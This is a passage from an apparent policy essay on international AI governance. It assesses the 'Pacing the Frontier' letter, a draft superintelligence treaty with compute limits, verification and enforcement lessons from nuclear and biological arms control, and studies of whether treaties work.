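The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is more modest. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories want the US government to support joint work with other countries on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools are for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories can therefore agree on the request while disagreeing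 about whether a slowdown is necessary yet.

This request has a single, identifiable addressee, unlike the superintelligence statement. But "support" could mean anything from a speech to a billion dollars in funding. The request does not specify which other countries would take part, which tools they should build first, or who would decide when to use them. Congress could turn part of it into a policy by, for example, giving a named agency $50 million and two years to test ways of checking what the chips in a data centre are doing, and by inviting Chinese engineers to try to defeat those methods.

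It would be unfair to criticise either document for not being a treaty, because every added detail loses some signatures. A statement that sets a computing limit, for example, will not attract people who want a different limit. A call can also provide evidence about whether a slowdown is politically feasible. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi became more hopeful partly because the letter showed that such a request could win this much support, including endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. But someone still has to write a specific policy before anyone can assess whether it would work.

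### From 107 ideas to three recommendations

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), the Oxford study behind the earlier claim that nations underinvest in preventing disasters, was a serious attempt to turn general concern into specific actions. Its researchers gathered 107 ideas from experts and removed any that were "too general to imply a clear course of action". They scored the rest on difficulty, value and the resources already going to each, then chose 17 to investigate and narrowed those to six, then three. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped, and Finland's foreign ministry paid for the work.

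They also removed ideas so specific that only one actor could pursue them. This made sense in advice to diplomats in general, but it excluded the proposals that made clearest who should act. For example, the recommendation on solar radiation management, meaning attempts to cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, called on "members of the international governance community" to build awareness of the policy issues, with a view to eventually regulating research. It named no specific actor, so officials could not tell whether the job was theirs, and critics could not later identify who had failed to do it.

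A more specific proposal was available in a draft code of conduct for geoengineering research, which the study cites. One article recommends an international scheme to compensate people harmed by the technology. States have since failed to agree even on a first step. In 2019 Switzerland and its partners asked the UN Environment Assembly to commission an assessment of geoengineering, but withdrew the request after the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. Switzerland led another attempt in 2024 that was also withdrawn.

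The recommendation on engineered pandemics was more specific. International bodies would plan for a pathogen designed to be worse than any natural disease, and would rehearse the response. The study lists organisations that should take part, including the World Health Organization, Interpol and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention. It suggests starting with a tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through a scenario, among states that already trust each other, such as the members of the European Union. It also cites a case in which an exercise helped change policy. The US government bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American in 2002, partly because a smallpox exercise had exposed poor preparation.

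Private organisations have since run exercises of this kind, which are easy to organise because they don't require ratification. Johns Hopkins University ran one in 2018 about an engineered virus, in which most of the decision-makers were American. In 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference held another, about an engineered strain of monkeypox, with participants from several countries. It is unclear whether the 2017 recommendation influenced either exercise.

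The last recommendation, to build international attention to existential risk, included options ranging from a one-day training course to a UN office for existential risk reduction. The Global Priorities Project acknowledged that every option could succeed and still lead to no tangible results. It worried in particular that a weak UN office would lack the power to do anything itself but would still let other agencies feel that these risks were no longer their problem. This usually happens to institutions with no task. A proposal for a new body should therefore include at least one decision that the body could take and that nobody can take now.

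Attention to existential risks has grown. In the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 2024, governments acknowledged "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The Global Priorities Project expected a resolution like this to have little direct effect but thought it could help in later negotiations. That is a reasonable assessment of the Pact as well.

A precise policy can still be a bad one. In a side note, the study gave qualified support to a new World Bank facility that would insure poor countries against epidemics, with $500 million of cover and a numerical trigger for payment. It warned that the facility's value for engineered pandemics depended on the trigger being broad enough. When Ebola killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2018 and 2020, the insurance paid nothing, because the terms also required a certain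 number of deaths in a second country. The World Bank let the facility lapse in 2021. However, the trigger's exact wording made it easy for critics to see why it had failed.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The draft by Scher and colleagues answers most of the seven questions. The table lists its main articles and some of the points each defers or leaves unresolved.

| Article | What it provides | What it leaves open |
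|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | States do not build superintelligence and stop anyone in their territory from building it | What counts as progress towards it (the later articles give limits) |
| II. Definitions | Numerical limits for training and for clusters of chips | Exact definitions of AI chips and the equipment for making them |
| III. Governance | The United States and China form an Executive Council above a technical body | Which other states join the Council |
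| IV. Training | A ban on large training runs and approval for medium ones | How to monitor medium runs, and which safe uses to exempt |
| V. Existing chips | States find larger clusters within 120 days and put them in declared sites | Approved ways to destroy old chips |
| VI. New chips | The technical body coordinates monitoring of chip factories and sales | Which factories and products this covers |
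| VII. Use of chips | Inspectors and instruments check what the chips are doing | Which methods to use, especially at military sites |
| VIII. Research | States restrict research that would make the limits ineffective | The line between monitored and forbidden research |
| IX. Researchers | A national agency in each state enforces the research rules | The penalties |
| X. Information | States share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and admit inspectors to suspected sites | What happens if a Council member blocks an inspection |
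| XI. Disputes | An accused state responds within days, and the Council can then rule | How the Council rules against its own members |
| XII. Protective actions | States may use sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, force | How much evidence justifies an attack |

The treaty targets AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but no inspector can test for that ability before the system exists. Under the definitions in Article II, states therefore assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This lets inspectors measure computation without having to judge the developer's intentions.

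Nobody may use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of computer arithmetic, to train a new model. The limit for further training an existing model is 10²³ FLOP, because a developer could otherwise get around the ban by improving an old model. Anyone planning to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must submit the code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips widely used for AI, must be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

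Under favourable conditions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore train small models easily, but a forbidden run would be very slow.

However, the arrangement depends on how much computation a given level of ability requires. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which this requirement falls to a third each year. If that continued for a little over four years, the requirement would fall a hundredfold, and a week on an unmonitored cluster would produce what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. They therefore propose restricting research as well as computing, though they admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

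The research rules are also much less exact than the computing limits. Article VIII covers methods that would "significantly" raise a general model's capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the resources it needs. A division of the technical body would decide what these words mean, and therefore how many people the treaty restricts. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. A rule covering only the company staff would be roughly as demanding as security clearance in a sensitive industry, but one covering everyone who attends the conferences would govern much of an academic field.

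The voting rules may be a more serious weakness. Article X requires consensus in the Executive Council to inspect a suspected site, and at first the Council has only two members. If China suspected a secret project in Nevada, the United States could apparently veto the inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. A finding of violation under Article XI seems to need consensus too. The two powers would still have inspectors at declared sites, and their own spies. But if one caught the other cheating, it could not use the treaty's milder collective penalties and would have to act alone, by methods that range from sanctions to military strikes.

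States other than the two leaders would have a different complaint. A Brazilian university would need the consent of both Washington and Beijing to train a medium-sized model, and the draft does not guarantee Brazil a seat on the Council that controls the limits.

The head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, which partly addresses the worry about locking in a bad threshold. But the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Because progress in algorithms steadily weakens a fixed limit, a deadlock between the two powers would usually favour the looser rule.

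The draft treaty is also becoming outdated. Scher and colleagues thought it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They focused on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. Eleven months later, according to the text that thezvi reproduces, the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. If those companies are right, a state could obey the limits on training and still make dangerous progress by using its existing models for research. The treaty would forbid that research, but inspectors would have to recognise it among everything else the models were doing, which Scher and colleagues concede is much harder than detecting a large training run.

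They accept that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They propose to start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add duties as support grows. A funder would do better to judge a proposal for one of these early measures than the whole treaty, because somebody could start work on it now.

### When vagueness is useful

States often agree on a framework first and on duties later, sometimes for good reason. In the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, they promised to take "appropriate measures" and to cooperate on research, but did not commit to cutting any particular chemical. The science was still uncertain, and governments disagreed about controls. Two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which set limits. If they had insisted on limits in 1985, they might have set the wrong ones or reached no agreement.

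Rules can also be written too early. The Global Priorities Project describes this as a dilemma in controlling any new technology, since nobody yet knows what form the technology will take and the rules may not suit it. Even the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspection to separate agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Supporters of an empty agreement can say all of this too. The Vienna Convention was different because someone was assigned to work on the missing parts, with a target date. The convention set up a regular conference of its parties and a procedure for adopting protocols. The states that negotiated it also passed a resolution asking the UN Environment Programme to continue work on a protocol about the main ozone-depleting chemicals, with 1987 as the target. For each question that a proposal leaves unanswered, we can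 ask who has to answer it, by when, and with what information. The MIRI draft does fairly well on this test, because it generally assigns unfinished definitions to a technical body with a staff and a budget. The request in "Pacing the Frontier" does worse, although a government that wanted to act on it could supply an agency and a date within weeks.

It also helps to ask what would change if every party honoured the agreement. The Vienna Convention at least required governments to exchange data that would make the later argument about limits easier to settle. Even an agreement that was warmly welcomed is empty so far if all the parties could honour it without spending money, revealing information or giving up a plan.

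The framework-first approach is especially risky for AI because it is slow. Four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol's entry into force in 1989. If AI algorithms kept improving at their historical rate for that long, the computation needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of 81. Negotiators could reasonably set the number last, but they would need to decide early who sets it and how quickly that body can change it.

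## Whether compliance could be verified and enforced

Under any agreed limit, each government will want to know whether the others are complying and what it could do if they weren't. Verification is how the parties check on one another, and it works as a series of steps. First, somebody notices a sign of a possible breach, such as a large building that draws an unexplained amount of electricity. Inspectors then visit, or the suspected state offers an explanation. The other parties, or a body acting for them, decide whether there has been a breach. If there has, they respond, ideally in a way that leaves the cheater worse off than if it had complied.

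If each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time when the one before it has succeeded, the chance that a breach meets a response is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If getting away with it is worth 100 to the cheater, a penalty of about 145 is enough to make cheating a loss on average, so a fairly unreliable process can still deter. But if the first three steps succeed 95% of the time and governments respond to only one finding in ten, the chance of a response drops below 9%, and the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. It would still have to exceed 900 if the first three steps never failed.

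North Korea is an example of weak enforcement. In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. The agency reported this to the UN Security Council in 1993, but North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Finding out in time

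A response must also come early enough to make a difference. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that discovering a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model gives inspectors information but no warning. The IAEA sets its detection deadlines with this in mind. It aims to detect the diversion of 8 kilograms of separated plutonium within a month, because a state could turn that into a weapon within weeks. For low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, the goal is a year.

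*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates a similar deadline for a pause in AI development between two rival powers. In its model, the follower starts six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because about four fifths of its early progress comes from picking up the leader's advances, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, doubling their computing power every six months, so a follower that secretly restarts after two years needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

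The other side therefore has less and less time to react, and needs closer monitoring to deter cheating. In Gan's main example, this monitoring costs more than it is worth once the time to react falls below 6.89 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If the follower begins with as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

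The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan assumes what each country gains from the pause and takes several other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The general result, that a pause on training becomes harder to police over time unless the parties also limit their stock of chips, is more credible. For example, detecting a violation and agreeing on a response might take eight months: two for analysts to spot a suspicious site, one for diplomats to arrange a visit, two for the parties to agree on a finding, and three for them to agree on a response. That would fit within the window at the start of Gan's pause, but not by month 19.

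Gan counts the cost of monitoring in resources and leaves out the danger of exposing secrets, which may be the larger cost.

### Why governments refuse inspectors

A state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but that access may also show them where it is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use this trade-off to explain why states seldom allow it. In their model, monitoring must reveal enough that a state would not gain by cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The first condition sets a minimum level of openness and the second sets a maximum, so an agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

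As an example with invented numbers, suppose inspections need a 60% chance of detecting cheating to deter it, and the inspected state can safely allow inspections with up to a 75% chance. The two sides could then agree on any level from 60% to 75%. If that state moved a secret weapons laboratory into the inspected building, the most it could safely allow might fall to 50%, and no agreement would be possible even though both sides would gain from one.

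The minimum monitoring an agreement needs rises when a state could arm quickly, when arming would greatly change the balance of power, or when the forbidden activity looks like ordinary civilian work. The maximum a state can accept falls when the monitored site holds other secrets. Coe and Vaynman find that without this trade-off, a deal is always available and monitoring never has to be perfect. This holds even if the cheater could arm fast and the victim could respond only slowly, because a victim that detects cheating at once is no worse off than without the agreement. Slower detection weakens this protection, so Gan's windows still matter.

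Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open yard where spies could see it, so countries could check compliance without admitting inspectors. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so limits on bombers would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen, making its promise to defend France look worthless.

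Iraq in the 1990s shows how a state's refusal to cooperate with inspectors can mislead. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. Coe and Vaynman conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the trade-off between transparency and security. That conclusion is harder to accept, because a government that wanted Saddam gone might have found another reason to invade.

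Daley takes a rival explanation from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Technical evidence can show how likely a violation is to escape notice, but politicians decide how much risk they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Politicians, not seismologists, chose both numbers. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents succeed only because monitoring strict enough to satisfy them would usually be unsafe. Under either explanation, anyone assessing a proposal should ask what inspectors would see besides evidence of compliance.

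### Inspectors at missile plants and reactors

Good design can reduce the conflict. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range. The missiles travelled on launchers that could move at night and evade satellites, so satellite surveillance was not enough. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms either.

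The second round of talks narrowed inspectors' access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Inspectors also had to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how they did this with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. American negotiators accepted the risk that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

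Nuclear safeguards rely on a third party, the IAEA. Governments declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the declarations against what they find on site and against evidence from cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. In principle, the inspectors tell other governments only whether a state is complying. This makes it easier to verify compliance without exposing the state's secrets, as long as the state trusts the agency not to leak and its rivals trust the agency not to cover anything up.

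Accounting for declared nuclear material does not reveal what a state has failed to declare. Before 1991, Iraq secretly pursued a bomb while inspectors visited its declared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but states can choose whether to adopt it. Even the unusually strict 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave inspectors much better access to civilian sites than to military bases. Coe and Vaynman defend that gap, arguing that Iran would not have accepted a deal without it.

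### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union was one of those five, and one of the three governments that looked after the convention's official documents. While negotiating and joining the convention, it was expanding its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for civilian. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

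In 1980 the United States publicly raised suspicions about the previous year's anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, but nobody could demand a visit, and scientists argued for years over whether contaminated meat had caused it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme from inside. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Russia, Britain and the United States then arranged visits to each other's sites, but these stopped in the mid-1990s before the Russian military laboratories had been opened to visitors. Suspicion arose early, but confirmation came 13 years after the outbreak, and no penalty followed that would have deterred another government.

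It is uncertain whether inspectors would have done much better. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons, as Daley notes. Iraq also hid most of its biological programme from very intrusive inspections until, according to Coe and Vaynman, Saddam's son-in-law defected. Still, the right to visit Sverdlovsk in 1979 would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to maintain that tainted meat caused the anthrax outbreak there.

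From 1995 to 2001, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheater and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the United States thought the minimum transparency needed to detect cheating was more than the maximum it could safely accept. Disputes over export controls also hurt the talks. That December, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned without agreement.

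Since 2006 the convention has had an Implementation Support Unit, which organises meetings and handles the reports that states send each other. It began with three staff, and a review conference in 2022 added a fourth, while the body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has about 500 staff. The same 2022 conference set up a working group to strengthen the biological convention, including through measures on compliance and verification. Governments wanted the group to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, and otherwise before the next review conference, due by 2027. The 2025 target passed without a verification system, and Daley wrote in August 2026 that the convention still had none. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can hold up the group's proposals.

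### What inspectors could see of AI

How easily an AI agreement could be verified depends on what it limits. In their chapter of a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its military and civilian uses look alike and run through the whole economy, so any inspection would reach into military and industrial secrets. This argument is convincing for a promise not to use AI in certain weapons. Compliance with a limit on very large training runs is easier to observe, because such a run needs thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and cooling, and usually a big building.

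The chips are also hard to make. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that fewer than two dozen factories could produce advanced chips in 2023, which makes it possible to count chips as they leave. Interwar governments could in theory have made aircraft easier to monitor by restricting civilian ones too, though this would have badly hurt their economies. The MIRI draft treaty would similarly ban every training run above a certain size, including harmless ones.

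According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that large computing clusters are being used as their owners declare, and that nobody is using a cluster without declaring it. The paper describes six largely independent ways of doing this, based on features inside the chips, two kinds of device attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are. The table combines both sources' judgements.

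| What the parties want to know | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the large data centres are | Electricity data, satellite and heat images | Usable now, but only as a rough guide |
| What equipment a declared site contains | Visits by inspectors | Usable now, but slow and not continuous |
| Whether insiders know of a breach | Whistleblower schemes and interviews | Nearly ready, with uncertain effectiveness |
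| Where individual chips are | A chip registry and timed signals from trusted servers | Needs engineering, but no basic research |
| What declared chips are doing | Network monitors and power sensors | Unsolved technical problems |
| How much computation a chip has performed | A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread |
| Whether several governments approved a run | Shared cryptographic control | No prototype |

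Governments could start looking for large data centres now, but they can't yet prove what is happening inside one without seeing a lot of confidential information. They can't tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone. Software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the operators had no reason to hide it.

Baker and colleagues are optimistic that all six approaches could eventually work, and they found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. But theirs is a working paper, and many of the devices it describes do not exist yet. It also covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months. The MIRI draft would require owners to declare anything above the equivalent of 16 H100s, which would be much harder to check. Checking compliance with the draft's restrictions on research would need further methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier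 AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidates and ranks them by an informal assessment of their benefits and drawbacks.

Metering may also come too late. Added together, Ansari's figures suggest that a metering programme that began today would take five and a half to eight years to reach wide coverage. If algorithms kept improving at the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed for a given ability would fall in that time by a factor of about 420 to 6,600, so even meters that worked perfectly might enforce a limit that no longer restricted much. A limit on training also doesn't cover the extra computation that developers use to get more out of finished models when they run.

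Dispersed hardware weakens the other assumption, that a dangerous project needs one big building. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on machines spread across continents. These models are small by current standards, and it is unclear whether the approach can keep up with the best ones. Ansari thinks that if it does, large training runs could stop being physically visible within a decade. Chip-making may also become less concentrated, since China is investing heavily in its own factories.

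Some researchers hope that better technology will end the conflict between reassuring others and keeping secrets. Harack writes in *AI Verification* (2026) that new tools could make rules on AI credible without requiring states or companies to expose their secrets. Daley doubts that anyone can guarantee those secrets would be safe from a capable government. Software that detects a forbidden run can also infer a laboratory's schedule from harmless-looking data, and a rival can store that data until it has better software. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) gives the same warning about arms control in general.

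Daley expects a government that fears spying to share less, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. He expects opponents of the agreement in the other country to then demand closer inspection, which increases the fear of spying. He suggests that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. This seems a sensible test for any proposed device, although it wouldn't limit what ordinary spies can learn.

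### What a breach would cost

Plans for reducing existential risk tend to give less detail on punishing violations than on detecting them. A forum essay, *What if states don't listen?*, has a table of the reasons why states fail to act and the remedies that people in the effective altruism community usually propose. These are research for governments that lack knowledge, funding for those that lack means and lobbying for those that lack a motive. The table has a question mark for governments that simply refuse. The essay suggests restricting state sovereignty, but gives little detail on who would impose this on the United States or China.

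The simplest response to a breach is for everyone else to stop complying. This needs no court, and the threat is believable whenever a state would rather race than be the only one holding back, as in the invented game. However, carrying it out brings back the danger that the agreement was supposed to remove. It can also be slow: the United States accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. The threat has almost no force for biological weapons, because the United States had given up its own in 1969 and did not want to rebuild them.

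Withdrawing benefits can punish a violation without starting a new race, but only if the agreement supplied some, such as the shared technology in Stafford and Trager's bargain. In Kreps and colleagues' collection on preventing attacks on AI projects, Karl Mueller argues that rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour. A rival also has to believe that they will last. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and restored its sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to its limits. Other governments may have concluded that compliance does not guarantee the reward.

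Trade measures are the most developed option for enforcing an AI agreement, and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries outside it, is a precedent. Governments can refuse to export chips or chip-making machines, and cloud companies can close accounts. This works while a few friendly countries control the supply. Ansari cites a model in which overly strict controls backfire by pushing the rival to develop its own industry. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so it has less left to threaten, although it could offer to relax the restrictions as a reward for compliance. Chips that stopped working without a regularly renewed licence would give much stronger leverage, so most countries that import chips would probably object to them.

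Threats of force are most credible against weak states and least credible between the United States and China, where they would matter most for AI. Mueller thinks the two countries' nuclear arsenals would do much to discourage large attacks on either one's AI infrastructure. Threatening such an attack is therefore a poor way to enforce a treaty between them. States can also use force over a violation that did not happen, as in Iraq in 2003.

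Smaller penalties are easier to believe, so it makes sense to agree on a series of them in advance. Daley suggests closer inspection as one step and suspending access to each other's markets as another. In the eight-month example, agreeing beforehand could also save most of the three months that the parties spend deciding what to do.

### Asking too much and assuming too much

It is fairer to judge an agreement by how large a violation could go unnoticed, and whether it would matter, than by whether any violation could. No system catches everything, so the stricter test would rule out every agreement. In the 1930s the British Admiralty knew that spies would miss ships slightly above the permitted tonnage, and did not much care. A few hidden missiles would not have overturned the nuclear balance in 1987. A missed violation may matter more with superintelligence, if one hidden project could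 be decisive. Even then, we should compare the agreement with having none, in which case nobody would be inspecting anything and the same project could go ahead openly.

Supporters of international cooperation make a mistake when they write a treaty around devices that nobody has built. It is safer to make pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics, then see which agreements could still be verified. IAPS's *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a 2025 report from Oxford that takes this approach.

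Research on verification can also begin before governments are ready to sign. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the monitoring system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. There will probably be less time for AI, so Daley proposes short rounds of joint testing, which could start unofficially. An agreement for 2027 would have to rely on declarations, site visits and whistleblowers, and limit only activities that these can reveal. A proposal that needs a meter on every chip would have to wait until the 2030s, and its supporters should explain what will make the parties comply until then.

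## What the record of past treaties shows

Even a proposal that is specific and easy to check can become a treaty that changes nothing. History is the main evidence on how often this happens, but governments have concluded more than 250,000 treaties, so almost anyone can find an example that supports their view. Optimists about cooperation on AI or pandemics tend to cite the agreement that saved the ozone layer, while pessimists tend to cite the failure to put atomic energy under international control in 1946. Research that covers many treaties at once is a safer starting point.

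### What evaluations of many treaties found

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to collect every statistical study of whether a treaty among three or more countries did what its drafters intended. They went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 studies (Hoffman, *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Democracy Without Borders). About 82 of these gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties (co-author Mathieu Poirier in *Do International Treaties Work?*, Nautilus).

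The studies measured different outcomes, such as child labour and trade, so to combine them the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). If a treaty seems to reduce child labour by 4 percentage points and the standard error is 2 points, Z is 2, roughly the level at which researchers stop attributing a result to chance. But Z also rises with the amount of data, so a small effect in a huge dataset can have a higher Z than a large effect in a small one. Trade figures cover thousands of pairs of countries over decades, which may have made trade treaties look more effective than they were.

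On average, treaties on trade and finance had the intended effect, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect. A few of the latter seemed to do harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, note that studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing that they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

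The team also compared four features of treaty design. Outside trade and finance, rules on transparency, oversight and complaints made no detectable difference, but treaties with enforcement, such as fines or expulsion, did better. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties outside those two fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, enforcement mechanisms existed in 9 of the 20 trade and finance treaties, 2 of the 5 environmental treaties, and none of the other 28. If those counts are right, all the review's evidence on enforcement outside trade and finance comes from two environmental treaties. Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. There are good theoretical reasons to want penalties, but we can't conclude from these figures that adding them would make a failing security treaty work.

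Treaties with fewer parties also seemed to do better. Effects were largest soon after signing, much smaller after ratification, and gone by the time a treaty took legal force. The researchers think the negotiations themselves may change behaviour, by attracting attention and bringing officials together. Constructivists, a third school of international relations that Xiao describes in *International Cooperation Against Existential Risks*, would expect this because they hold that shared ideas shape what states regard as their interests. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already started to behave better, or when they want to look better for a while.

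The review is limited as evidence about existential risk in several ways. It covers only five environmental treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman accept that researchers may not have studied some treaties well enough to detect a benefit. A treaty that almost every country joins is also hard to evaluate because few outsiders remain for comparison. The team left out two-country treaties, which excluded most nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow and would have excluded a deal between the United States and China. Still, given the review's findings, someone who proposes a large treaty outside trade and finance should explain why it would do better than most of the others.

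### Why high compliance can mean little

Another way to judge treaties is to ask whether states keep them, and by that measure the record usually looks better. By the mid-1990s a number of scholars had found that states mostly comply, even with little enforcement, and had inferred that future agreements could also manage without much of it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, largely accepted the finding but rejected the inference. They were interested in the *depth* of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They argued that states often comply because they write treaties that require little such change.

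An invented example shows why depth matters. Two countries pollute the same lake. When either country cuts a unit of pollution, each country gains 4, and cutting *q* units costs a country *q*². Without a treaty, each country cuts 2 units, because a third would cost it 5 more and bring it only 4. The table shows what happens under three possible treaties.

| Cut the treaty requires | Each country's payoff if both comply | Improvement over no treaty | Extra payoff from cheating (cutting only 2) |
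|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 units | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 units | 16 | 4 | 4 |

The shallowest treaty will have perfect compliance without inspectors or penalties, but it achieves nothing. Moving from 3 units to 4 adds only 1 to the treaty's benefit but makes cheating four times as tempting, so the expected penalty has to be four times as large. A drafter who left enforcement out of the third treaty because the first worked without it would find parties cheating.

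We would therefore learn very little from perfect compliance with the Trump–Xi understanding on human control of military AI, unless we knew that one of the militaries had planned to act differently. A breach also doesn't show that a treaty failed. If countries around a lake each promise to cut pollution by 4 units and cut only 3, all of them are in breach, but the lake is cleaner than if they had fully obeyed a treaty requiring cuts of less than 3.

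### Ozone, smallpox, carbon and the atom

Individual cases can suggest why some agreements are both deep and successful. The table compares four agreements, two of which worked. The benefit-cost ratios come from Ohl, who draws on the economist Scott Barrett.

| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Smallpox eradication, 1967–1980 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Baruch Plan, 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it required | Replacing a family of industrial chemicals | Vaccination and tracing of outbreaks | Changes in how rich economies use energy | Giving up national control of atomic energy |
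| Benefits to costs | About 11 to 1 | About 159 to 1 | Disputed | Unknown |
| Who gained | Nearly every country | Every country | Mostly future people | Everyone, if it worked |
| Sanctions | Trade restrictions on outsiders | None | Weak and easy to escape | Punishment without a veto |
| Substitutes | Available within years | A cheap vaccine | Mostly expensive at the time | None for the bomb |

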